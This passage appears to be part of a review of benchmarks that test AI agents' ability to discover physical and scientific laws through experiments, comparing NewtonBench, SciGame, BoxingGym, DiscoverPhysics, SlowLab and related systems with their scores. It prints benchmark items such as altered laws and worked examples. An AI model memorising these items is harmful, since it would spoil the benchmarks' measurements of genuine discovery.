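Gemini and o4-mini solved fewer than half as many problems at the last level as at the first. Most of that drop came before the variables were renamed. Renaming them reduced Gemini's total by only another five problems and o4-mini's by four, while Claude's fell by nine.

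Lost memory does not explain the whole drop, because the text at level 1 describes the physical set-up, and a good physicist could in principle derive the equation from it without any experiments. Level 1 therefore largely tests reasoning, while level 4 largely tests experimentation. The agents adjusted by running more experiments at level 4. On the tasks it solved, o4-mini ran an average of 7 at level 1 and 20 at level 4. But on the largest problems, those with ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini still succeeded only at level 1. On some other problems, a model succeeded with little information but failed with more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not use prior knowledge consistently, though chance differences between runs could also explain some of these cases.

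A further weakness of hiding names is that an agent can still recognise a real law from its measurements. For example, a pendulum's period for small swings is $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $L$ is its length and $g$ the strength of gravity. An agent that sees only var_1 and var_2 might set both to 1 and get 6.283, which is 2π. Quadrupling var_1 doubles the output, and quadrupling var_2 halves it. After these three measurements, the agent can identify the pendulum and fill in the rest from memory. SciGym's scrambled identifiers have the same limitation.

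### Altering the law

NewtonBench changes the law itself. Zheng and colleagues started with 12 textbook laws, one from each of 12 areas of physics:

- Newton's law of gravitation, Coulomb's law for electric charges, and Ampère's law for the force between wires
- Hooke's law, damped oscillation, and the speed of sound in a gas
- Fourier's law of heat conduction, and the heat needed to warm an object
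- Snell's law of refraction, and Malus's law for polarised light
- radioactive decay, and the Bose–Einstein distribution from quantum statistics

The designers then changed operators or numbers in each formula, for example by turning an addition into a multiplication or a square into a cube. An easy law is one or two changes away from the textbook law, a medium law adds one or two changes to an easy one, and a hard law adds one or two to a medium one. Each textbook law has three chains of easy, medium and hard versions, which makes 108 altered laws. They did not allow new variables or changes that only undid earlier ones.

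The units still have to balance. Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $F$ is a force in newtons, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are masses in kilograms, and $r$ is a distance in metres. This requires $G$ to have the unit N·m²/kg². If the exponent of $r$ becomes 1.5, the right-hand side no longer comes out in newtons. NewtonBench fixes this by giving the constant a new unit, N·m^1.5/kg², and calling it $G'$. Every law in the benchmark contains at least one constant that can absorb a change in this way. As a result, the agent cannot spot an altered law by checking its units.

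### Three measurements that expose an altered law of gravity

One of the easy laws in NewtonBench is

$$F = G'\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^{1.5}}, \qquad G' = 6.674 \times 10^{-5}$$

Suppose the agent measures the force between two masses of 2 at a distance of 4, and then changes one thing at a time.

| | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $r$ | Force | What the textbook law predicts from measurement A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
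| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| B | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.834 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6.674 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.674 × 10⁻⁵ |

Measurement B gives the change away. Doubling the distance should divide the force by 4, but it divides it by only 2.83. If the force depends on a power of the distance, that power is

$$n = \frac{\log(3.337/1.180)}{\log(8/4)} = 1.5$$

Measurement C shows that the force is still proportional to the first mass. It would also distinguish this law from the harder versions. The medium law in the same chain has $(m_1 m_2)^2$ in the numerator, so doubling one mass would multiply the force by 4. The hard law has $(m_1 + m_2)^2$, so the force would grow by a factor of 36/16 = 2.25. A non-integer exponent of about 1.17 on each mass would also give 2.25, so for the hard law the agent needs a fourth measurement with both masses doubled. This multiplies the force by 4 if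 the law contains a sum, and by about 5.06 if it contains the non-integer exponents.

An agent that varied only the masses at $r = 1$ would never see a change to the exponent of $r$, because every power of $r$ equals 1 there.

In one run published by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 took measurements A and B, among many others, but still submitted the inverse-square law. The researchers attribute this to weak arithmetic. In another run, it used Python to try 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and found 1.5. Arithmetic is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-4.1 could have ruled out its answer by dividing the reading from A by the reading from B.

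### Surrounding systems and scores

Each of the 108 laws appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the plainest setting, the agent sets the inputs of the law and reads off its output. In the other two, called simple and complex systems, additional equations relate the law to what the agent can measure. For the speed of sound, the simple system is a gas chamber with a wall at a distance $d$. The agent chooses the gas, its temperature and the distance, but it only learns how long an echo takes to return. The prompt includes the equation $t = 2d/v$, since the sound travels to the wall and back. The agent has to use this to convert every reading into a speed before it can study how speed depends on temperature. Complex systems have more of these additional equations (2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 in simple systems).

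An agent gets up to 10 rounds of experiments with 20 measurements in each. The main score is the share of tasks on which the submitted formula is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. A language model judges equivalence, and its judgements matched those of human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs.

| | Easy law, plain setting | Hard law, complex system | All tasks | All tasks, with Python |
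|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 40% | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 17% | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90% | 5% | 53% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 6% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 3% | 43% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 1% | 6% | 19% |

These are six of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, with four runs each. GPT-5 found 88% of the hard laws in the plain setting, but 65% of the same laws in simple systems and 40% in complex ones. A designer can therefore make a task much harder by complicating the surrounding system, without making the law any stranger. Noise also reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy, by 12–16% at the lowest noise level in the test, 0.0001.

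Python helped the weaker models and slightly hurt most of the stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models with Python settle too early on a formula that fits fairly well. One pair of runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash is consistent with that explanation. The task was to find a heat law with an exponent of 2.5, and without Python the model worked out the exponent by hand. With Python, it tested a series of whole-number exponents, rejected each one, and submitted the textbook law that its data had already ruled out. The evidence is suggestive at best, as the researchers acknowledge, because their wider evidence comes from counting words such as "alternatively" and "verify" in the models' reasoning.

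Zheng and colleagues also checked whether models could solve the tasks from memory alone. They gave three models a description of each task but no data, and all three scored zero, even when the prompt told them that the law was not the usual one. This is good evidence that those models, the strongest of which was probably GPT-4.1, could not rely on memory. It is weaker evidence for newer models, because the NewtonBench paper prints all 108 altered laws and a model trained on the paper could have memorised them. Anyone using the benchmark now should therefore repeat the no-data test.

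Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a finite number of noise-free measurements is enough to solve any task. One of these assumptions is that a finite set of measurements can tell all the candidate laws apart, which is most of what the proof is meant to show.

Researchers still use NewtonBench in late 2026. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) uses it as the physics part of a larger test and points out that the agent already knows which variables matter. Scores from different papers may not match exactly, because papers can use different judges. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran all 324 tasks without noise and used Gemini 4 Argon to compare the formulas, whereas the original study used an open Nvidia model.

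### The same task with the real law and an altered one

NewtonBench contains only altered laws, so it cannot show how much an agent would have gained from knowing the real one. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this by building two simulated environments for each of 44 scientific relations, one with the original relation and one with an altered version. The two environments in each pair have identical inputs, outputs and limits. Twenty of the relations are classics, and the other 24 come from papers that appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the training cutoffs stated by the models' developers.

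Each task runs in three versions, in which the agent receives no measurements, receives a preset batch (four measurements in the main results), or chooses its own experiments one step at a time. In the main results, the agent succeeds only if its formula predicts hidden test cases accurately and exactly matches the true expression.

Memory helped a lot with the classic laws. On SciGame's prediction score, where 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.64 on the original classics without any measurements, and 0.32 on the original relations from the new papers. Choosing recent laws therefore halves the score a model can get without data but does not reduce it to zero. Some of the remaining score is presumably legitimate, because a model that knows physics can often guess the form of a new result from older theory.

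With four preset measurements, the nine models recovered between 18% and 67% of the original classic laws but none of the altered ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar knowledge hinders the models once the law changes.

The claim that knowledge helps on real laws is well supported. It is less certain that agents struggle with altered laws because they cling to the familiar ones. An altered law can be harder simply because it is more complicated, and the changes in SciGame include new nonlinear terms and interactions between inputs. Another SciGame result is also evidence against clinging. In a separate version of the task, the agent receives a formula that contains both the original and the altered law, with a hidden switch between them. GPT-6 Astra picked the right one more than 95% of the time after a single measurement. It readily gave up a familiar law when it could see the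 alternative, so its difficulty seems to lie in coming up with the alternative.

Preset and chosen experiments gave mixed results. These are the strict success rates on relations from the new papers:

| | Preset, original | Chosen, original | Preset, altered | Chosen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 6.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 13.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, rose from 9.7% to 16.7% on the altered relations when it chose its own experiments. Zhao and colleagues infer that choosing helps strong models and harms weak ones. However, agents that chose their own experiments had no preset limit on how many they could run, so Astra's gain may come from more data.

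SciGame also compares the two methods at eight measurements. The standard here is looser and requires accurate predictions but not the exact formula. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 65% of the altered relations with preset measurements and on 31% with its own. This comparison has the opposite bias, in favor of the preset batch. An agent with a preset batch has to answer after eight measurements, whereas an agent choosing its own counts as a failure at eight even if it would have answered correctly after its twelfth. A fairer test would tell both agents in advance that they have eight. Without such a test, SciGame does not settle whether these agents choose experiments better or worse than a fixed design does.

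### New terms in published formulas

Most laws that working scientists use are not famous, unlike most textbook laws. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each with a published formula and a public dataset. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, uses each problem twice.

The Real setting is a static test in which the agent gets the actual data and tries to find a formula that predicts unseen records better than the published ones do. A score of 50 means it has matched the best published formula.

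In the Parallel setting, the agent starts with no data and requests measurements from a simulator. The hidden law is a published formula with new structure added. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake might gain a term for energy that the rock absorbs along the way. The constants and the noise come from the real dataset, so the simulation stays close to the original problem. An agent scores 50 if it finds the published form, 75 if it also finds most of the added terms, and 100 for the complete law.

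| | Real: fit to unseen data | Parallel: structure found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 33.5 |

Huang and colleagues measured recall separately for each problem. They told 14 models only what the inputs and outputs were, and asked for the formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of a model's five attempts had the right structure. All 14 models recalled 11 of the formulas, and some but not all models recalled another 61. The remaining 46 were not recalled by any model. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, at 44%.

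In the Parallel setting, agents found the published form 92% of the time when every model could recall it and 61% of the time when none could. They found the complete law only 12–13% of the time, whether the formula was famous or obscure. Memory therefore helps agents find the published part of a law, but apparently not the new part. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form but none found the added structure.

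Eight of the 14 models averaged between 46 and 53 in the Parallel setting, which is about what an agent would score by submitting the published formula every time. So the share of complete laws found is more informative about discovery. GPT-6 found 42% of the complete laws, and 39% among the problems whose published formula no model could recall.

Models rank similarly in the two settings (the correlation between their average scores is 0.83), but results on individual problems differ. For GPT-6, the correlation across problems is only 0.06, so a good result on a real dataset gives almost no indication of whether the agent could work out the altered version of the same system by experiment. This is partly because one score rewards accurate predictions and the other rewards the right structure.

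### Inventing a world

A designer can also generate a system from scratch instead of using known science, as *Unsatz* does for its hidden worlds, so that the agent has no published answer to recall. Generated systems are easy to replace, so a designer can make new ones for each model and avoid the problem that NewtonBench has with its published list of laws.

Zheng and colleagues object that invented equations have little to do with real phenomena. An agent studying such equations can still use general habits, such as changing one input at a time or suspecting that a curve will level off, but it cannot use what it knows about enzymes or planets. This makes its results less useful for predicting how it would do in a chemistry laboratory, because much of a chemist's skill lies in knowing which explanations are worth testing.

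Recall can also help an agent when a program generates the worlds. The program has to draw on a set of equations and structures, and an agent that has seen enough of its output may learn what kinds of answer to expect. Keeping the generator private, or holding back some of its structures until the final test, would reduce this risk.

### Does an altered law punish good judgement?

Scientists are right to trust well-tested laws. If a student's measurements showed gravity weakening with the 1.5th power of distance, a sensible supervisor would check the apparatus before doubting the inverse-square law. A benchmark that penalizes an agent for the same caution might be rewarding agents that accept surprising data too easily.

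Zheng and colleagues reply that they intend the altered laws as stress tests of reasoning and do not claim that such laws could exist. They also warn the agent twice in the prompt that physics in the simulated universe may differ from ours, and in the main tests they tell it that the measurements contain no noise. Under those conditions, the agent has little reason to be cautious. Measurement B in the gravity example rules out the inverse-square law, however strongly the agent believed in that law beforehand.

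Noise makes the objection stronger. Suppose the agent starts out a million times more confident in the textbook law than in the altered one, and each reading at the longer distance has a typical error of 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that measurement A is exact. A reading of 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ is then about 4,000 times more likely under the altered law. After one such reading, the agent should still favour the textbook law by roughly 270 to 1. After a second, independent one, it should favour the altered law by about 14 to 1. It is therefore reasonable for an agent to keep favouring the textbook law after one noisy reading, but not after ten. A benchmark with noisy data and altered laws should allow enough repeat measurements to overturn a strong and reasonable belief.

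Some alterations also require the agent to abandon more than one formula. Zheng and colleagues classified their 108 laws by how badly they violate physical principles. They judged that 70 break nothing important and 14 break a pattern such as symmetry. In one of these 14, the gravitational force depends on only one of the two masses, so the two objects cannot pull on each other equally. The other 24 have worse violations, and include a heat law under which the heat grows without limit as the temperature difference shrinks to zero.

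If trusting sound principles hurt agents, they should do worst on the least plausible laws. Among easy laws, they did better on the least plausible ones, with an average accuracy of 61%, compared with 53% on the plausible ones. Among hard laws, accuracy was lower on the least plausible ones, at 15% compared with 22%. The comparison is rough because the groups contain different areas of physics, but it gives little sign of a large penalty. A user who is still worried can test agents on only the 70 plausible laws.

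Warning the agent creates another problem in NewtonBench. Every law there is altered, so an agent that always distrusts the textbook is never penalized for it. SciGame's pairs avoid this if the two versions look the same to the agent. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has a similar control. Fourteen of its 15 basic scenes each change one physical law, and the other is an ordinary room with three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing. An agent that reports a new law in that room has made a mistake that NewtonBench could not detect.

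## Choosing which experiments to offer and what they cost

A benchmark can test whether an agent chooses good experiments only if some experiments reveal much more than others and the agent's budget is too small to run them all. If every permitted experiment reveals the answer, an agent that picks at random does as well as a careful one, however well the benchmark hides the system.

Suppose a chemist has two candidate laws for the speed $v$ of a reaction at a concentration $S$ of the starting material. Under the first, $v = 2S$, the speed rises in proportion to $S$. Under the second, $v = 10S/(5+S)$, it levels off at 10. The chemist considers both equally likely, and a typical measurement error is 5% of the speed the first law predicts.

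| $S$ | $v = 2S$ | $v = 10S/(5+S)$ | Difference ÷ typical error | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.3 | 0.82 bits |
| 5 | 10.0 | 5.00 | 10 | 1.00 bits |
| 50 | 100 | 9.09 | 18 | 1.00 bits |

At $S = 0.1$, a reading of exactly 0.200 would raise the chemist's confidence in the first law from 50% to only 52%. The chemist would need about 100 readings there to pick the right law 98% of the time, whereas one reading at $S = 50$ is enough to determine which law is right.

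### Expected information gain

The last column of the table gives the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment would bring, computed before running it. For an experiment $d$ with possible results $y$, the formula is

$$\text{EIG}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y|d)}\big[\,H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, d)]\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is whatever the experimenter doesn't know, which in the example is which law is true. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit when the two laws are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. Each possible result of an experiment can change the probabilities of the two laws, and therefore the entropy. The gain is the average fall in entropy over all possible results, weighted by their probability. No experiment in the example can yield more than 1 bit, because the chemist starts with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

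The formula covers only the candidates on the list. If the real reaction slows down again at very high concentrations, neither law is right, but the formula gives an experiment no credit for revealing this.

### What the designer can set

The range of interventions on offer largely determines how much an agent gains from choosing experiments skillfully. An agent that picks $S$ at random between 0 and 50 has a 98% chance of getting a value above 1, so it hardly needs to think. If the options are instead 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, half of all random picks are nearly useless.

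The choice of concentration matters partly because readings are noisy. Without noise, the chemist could tell 0.200 from 0.196 with a single reading, and every concentration on offer would be equally good. The designer also has to decide whether a repeated experiment gets fresh noise. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) used ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions in which the noise is a fixed function of the conditions. Repeating a measurement returns the same number, so an agent that repeats its readings to average out the error, as a good experimenter might, wastes its budget.

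If a benchmark only caps the number of experiments, they all cost the same, and the agent should request the most informative one. Prices make the decision harder. If a reading at $S = 50$ cost five times as much as one at $S = 1$, the chemist should start with $S = 1$, which gives 0.82 bits for a fifth of the price. *Unsatz* prices its experiments.

The last two settings concern timing. Some laboratory equipment processes dozens of samples at once, and a benchmark can imitate this by accepting requests in batches, which gives the agent fewer chances to revise its plan. If results also arrive late, the agent has to decide whether to start new experiments before it sees the results of the current ones.

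### BoxingGym

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied expected information gain to language models. Its ten environments are built from published scientific models in fields from ecology to psychology. Each is a probability model with hidden parameters, and the agent can run up to ten experiments, one at a time. The table shows how GPT-4o did when it was told what the environment represented.

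| Environment | What one experiment measures | Error before experiments | Error after ten | Novice's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed rewards | Whether a person takes a smaller reward now or a larger one later | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Location finding | Signal strength at a chosen point | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 |
| Spread of a disease | Number of people infected at a chosen time | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
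| Exam answers | Whether a chosen student gets a chosen question right | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Animal growth | Length of a dugong (a sea mammal) at a chosen age | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Population growth | Number of peregrine falcons at a chosen time | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Cancer survival | Whether a chosen patient is alive after a mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Predators and prey | Population sizes at a chosen time | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
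| Emotions | How people think a gambler feels after a chosen game | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Moral dilemmas | Which group people want a self-driving car to save | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

An agent that always predicted the average outcome would get an error of 0, and lower is better. After ten experiments, GPT-4o still did worse than that in five of the ten environments. In four of them its average error had gone up, though with only five runs per environment, this could be due to chance.

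BoxingGym scores the experiments separately from the predictions. Because the designers know the true model, software can estimate the information gain of any experiment:

$$\widehat{\text{EIG}}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,0}, d)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,m}, d)}$$

The software draws one set of parameters, $\theta_{n,0}$, and simulates a result $y_n$ from it. It then divides the probability of that result under those parameters by its average probability under $M$ other random sets. If the ratio is usually large, the experiment's results distinguish well between parameter sets. The agent's regret is the gap between the information gain of its experiment and that of the best of 100 random ones.

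GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, predicted well in some environments but had higher regret, so good predictions don't guarantee good experiments. Regret only counts information about the parameters of the true model, so it can be high even when an agent that doesn't yet know the model's form sensibly runs an experiment to find it out.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the discovered model by having the agent explain it, within a word limit, to a second agent, the "novice", which then made predictions without seeing any data. This lets an agent express its theory in any form. But the novice is always GPT-4o, so the score also depends on how well GPT-4o can apply an explanation. In four environments, the novice's predictions after reading an explanation from another copy of GPT-4o were worse than the predictions GPT-4o had made before any experiments.

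Background knowledge didn't reliably help the agents either. They often predicted better when the prompt described the task only as abstract numbers, in some cases because the context led them to make an assumption they never revised. GPT-4o didn't consistently improve when given a tool for writing and fitting statistical models, partly because it tended to choose models that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship.

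These models are old, but newer ones still have trouble in BoxingGym. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the readings from 20 random experiments and a list of 12 formulas that included the true one. The model picked the true formula in 5 of 27 runs.

### DiscoverPhysics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulates 22 small worlds of moving particles with unusual physics. In one, the force between particles reverses direction periodically. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. Half of the worlds are public, and the rest are private.

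An agent has up to 16 rounds. In each round, it can release several test particles and choose settings such as their starting positions, velocities, charges and measurement times. The simulator returns their paths with 5% noise. The agent can also propose a law and have software fit its constants to the data. At the end, it submits a short explanation and a Python function that predicts how particles move.

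The first score is the function's prediction error on new particles. The second is Claude Opus 4.6's grade for the explanation, based on a rubric that experts wrote for each world. To pass, an agent needs an error below 10% of the variance in the particles' paths and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. An agent can meet one threshold and miss the other. In one world, the force fades more slowly with distance than it would under an inverse-square law, but Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law. Its predictions were accurate enough to pass, but its explanation scored only 0.5.

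| | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, best of five | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 5% | 9% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 9% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 9% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Four of the other five models never passed a world. Wiemann and colleagues report that the strongest agents pass about half of the worlds, but this is true only of Opus 4.7, and only when counting the best of five attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

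The researchers varied noise in two worlds, with very different effects. Explanation scores fell sharply above 20% noise in a world with two particles, but Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise in a world with 26. In one of those runs, after two identical experiments gave very different positions, it planned to repeat experiments to average out the error.

### Chosen experiments against random ones

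DiscoverPhysics has a second mode in which software sets the particles' starting conditions at random. The agent still sees the results, proposes laws and submits an answer, so any difference between the two modes comes from the choice of experiments. Both modes have the same number of rounds, which makes this a cleaner test than SciGame's comparison with preset experiments.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose the experiments themselves. Opus 4.7 benefited more, and it kept improving up to 16 rounds, while GPT-5.5's pass rate and explanation score barely rose after the fourth round. GPT-5.5 had the better explanations with budgets of two, four and eight rounds, but Opus 4.7 overtook it at 16. For the open models, it made little difference who chose the experiments.

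That last result may be because the open models choose experiments no better than chance, or because they can't draw conclusions even from good data. Giving them the data that Opus 4.7 collected would help distinguish these explanations. The size of the gap also depends on how good random experiments are in each world, as with the chemist's two menus, so gaps from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

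Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the world with the reversing force show a good and a bad choice of experiment. The force is proportional to $\cos(\pi t/2)$, so it reverses after one unit of time and completes a cycle in four. In the first run, the agent noticed that the velocities oscillated, asked for measurements over much longer times, and found the law. In the second, it guessed from the early data that the force was constant in time, and then requested even shorter experiments. At $t = 0.1$, the true force is only 1.2% weaker than at the start, so these experiments, like the reading at $S = 0.1$, gave almost the same result whether the guess was right or wrong.

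Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures in the harder worlds mainly to insufficient experimentation, but their classification of 50 failed runs from the two strongest models gives limited support for this explanation.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Experiments did not separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Calculation broke down when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
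| Code did not match the agent's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Stopped experimenting at the wrong time | 3 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting software | 2 | 2 |

Poor experiments and bad stopping decisions account for 12 of the 50 failures, and 11 of those 12 were by Opus 4.7. In one, the agent never varied a particle's inertia separately from other properties and concluded that inertia had no effect. The counts are approximate because Opus 4.7 itself classified the failures and had to name a single cause for each run. Oddly, the model that gained more from choosing its experiments also failed more often because of them. Opus 4.7 may have relied more on its experiments, so their quality affected its results more.

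### SlowLab

In BoxingGym and DiscoverPhysics, results arrive at once and a bad experiment uses up only one turn. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) makes experiments slow and irreversible. An agent runs a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for one year. Each experiment is a crop grown under six fixed settings, such as day temperature, hours of extra light and the target level of carbon dioxide. A crop takes 180 days, and an agent that stops one early loses it. The rules allow 16 crops, but a year is only long enough for about two in each compartment.

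The properties of the crop variety and the building are hidden from the agent and differ from site to site. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one group of settings. The agent's score is the profit per square metre that those settings would earn in three other years of recorded weather. It doesn't submit a model, so a good score doesn't show that the agent understands the greenhouse.

Ding and Feng preregistered their sample size, tests, prompts and code before the run. They tested three low-cost language models on 48 new sites and decided in advance that differences under €2 per square metre would be too small to matter. They compared the language models with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the most promising next trial.

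| | Before any experiments | After one year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | €29.34 | €33.62 | €4.28 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | €28.35 | €29.62 | €1.27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | €26.86 | €28.90 | €2.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | €25.36 | €28.02 | €2.65 |

The language models ended €3.99 to €5.60 behind the optimiser. Part of the gap existed before the year began, because the optimiser started from a standard grower's setting that the models didn't have. This worse start accounts for about €4.00 of DeepSeek's €5.60 gap, while about €3.00 of GLM's €3.99 gap came from learning less during the year. Ding and Feng suggest giving the models the same starting point, which would make the comparison fairer.

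Without that help, Bayesian optimisation did poorly. In the pilot, a plain version with no starting knowledge scored €7.30 below the grower's setting, so running its experiments for a year was worse than running none. Ding and Feng replaced it before the main study. They also reran the optimiser after finding an error that had scrambled its inputs. Before the correction, the language models trailed it by only €1.43 to €3.09.

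One of DeepSeek's campaigns illustrates how the models used the greenhouse. DeepSeek grew two crops under the same settings and waited 180 days for the results. It then planted one crop with much more light, heat and carbon dioxide and another with less. The first two had earned about €22 and €20, while the high-input crop lost €16 and the low-input crop earned €9. DeepSeek recommended the settings it had started with. It had tried only three combinations of settings all year, and the two new ones were so far from the first that they revealed little about whether small changes would have earned more.

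**Measurements during the season never changed what the models planted.** Each campaign split into two branches after the first planting. In one, the agent could read temperature, plant growth and other data while the crops grew, and in the other it saw only the totals at the end. Even with the extra readings, the models waited for the first crops to finish before planting more in 94–100% of campaigns. They could have kept some compartments free and planted them mid-season, as the optimiser did.

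This may not be a failure to use evidence, since the optimiser didn't benefit from the readings either. It used them to choose its mid-season crops and scored €0.72 lower with them than without, a difference that could be chance. The readings may contain little that helps in choosing the next crop. To test whether agents respond well to early signals, a designer would first have to show that some method earns more by responding to them.

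Ding and Feng also checked whether the models had drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence. They had the other methods make recommendations from the final data of 64 campaigns. On data collected by the language models, the optimiser's recommendations improved on the models' own by at most €1.67 on average. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from where the models started and which settings they tried.

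However, the size of the gap depends on the simulator. When Ding and Feng increased the flow of heat through the side walls on 16 of the sites, DeepSeek's deficit there shrank from €5.23 to €2.19, and MiMo did slightly better than the optimiser. The simulator had also failed an earlier check against temperature and humidity records from real greenhouses. The three models are cheap, at less than ten cents per campaign, so stronger models may do better.

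### Letting Bayesian software choose

Two systems from 2026 use a language model to propose candidate laws, since language models have learned many scientific formulas. Software then fits each law's constants, calculates how probable each law is, and selects the next experiment to best distinguish between them.

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent looks for the experiment on which the candidate laws disagree most. If the measurement noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the laws' predictions for an experiment have variance $\text{Var}[\mu]$, the information gain is roughly

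$$\text{EIG} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\text{Var}[\mu]}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For the chemist's reading at $S = 50$, this formula gives 3.2 bits (after converting from natural logarithms), although the true value can't exceed 1 bit. Murphy notes that the formula is an upper bound. It is still useful for ranking experiments. On ChemBench, the system uses a simpler version, the variance of the predictions alone.

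In ChemBench, an agent sets seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity, and looks for the law that gives a reaction's speed. With 25 measurements, Model Discovery Agent passed 78.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system running on the same language model. Better experiments explain only part of the gap, because LLM-AutoSciLab also tended to choose overcomplicated laws when it had little data. According to Murphy, this doesn't happen when LLM-AutoSciLab can take more measurements, as in its original tests.

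A narrower comparison isolates the choice of experiments. On 12 of the reactions, with 15 measurements each, the system's prediction error was about 31% of its error with random experiments (95% interval 13% to 70%). The language model also contributed a lot, as the system's pass rate at 15 measurements was 33 percentage points lower when Murphy restricted it to nine built-in laws.

Yuh and colleagues built a similar system, Bayesian Model Discovery, on Claude Opus 5.5. It values an experiment both for distinguishing between laws and for narrowing down the constants within each law. They tried several ways of choosing experiments on ChemBench, five BoxingGym environments and five DiscoverPhysics worlds, with these final prediction errors:

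| Experiments chosen for information about | ChemBench | BoxingGym | DiscoverPhysics worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and constants | 0.000015 | 0.010 | 0.00000009 |
| Laws only | 0.000019 | 0.011 | 0.0000082 |
| Constants only | 0.000016 | 0.017 | 0.0000036 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.000030 | 0.057 | 0.000036 |

Choosing experiments at random roughly doubled the error on ChemBench and multiplied it by more than five on BoxingGym. The 400-fold difference on the DiscoverPhysics worlds is less reliable, because in a later run the other methods, including random choice, came close to the best one by the end. The task was also narrower than the original, since the system set only two numbers per experiment.

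Comparisons like these help a benchmark's designer. If software that can pick informative experiments does no better than random choice, the benchmark can't be testing that skill in language models.

Yuh and colleagues also tested whether software weighs hypotheses better than the language model does, using only random experiments and a list of candidates that always included the true law. Prediction error was 4.7 times lower when software selected the law and fitted its constants than when Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the results directly. Much of that reduction came from better fitting. The software identified the true law more often than Claude on BoxingGym (17 of 27 runs, compared with 5) but less often on NewtonBench (55 of 70, compared with 63).

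The experiments that work best for Model Discovery Agent may not be the best for a language model working alone. Murphy had GPT-5.6 Luna predict reaction speeds from the data without writing down a law. The model did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with Model Discovery Agent's choices. An agent comparing two explicit formulas benefits from an experiment for which they predict different results, but an agent that estimates new values from similar past cases may learn more from measurements spread across the range.

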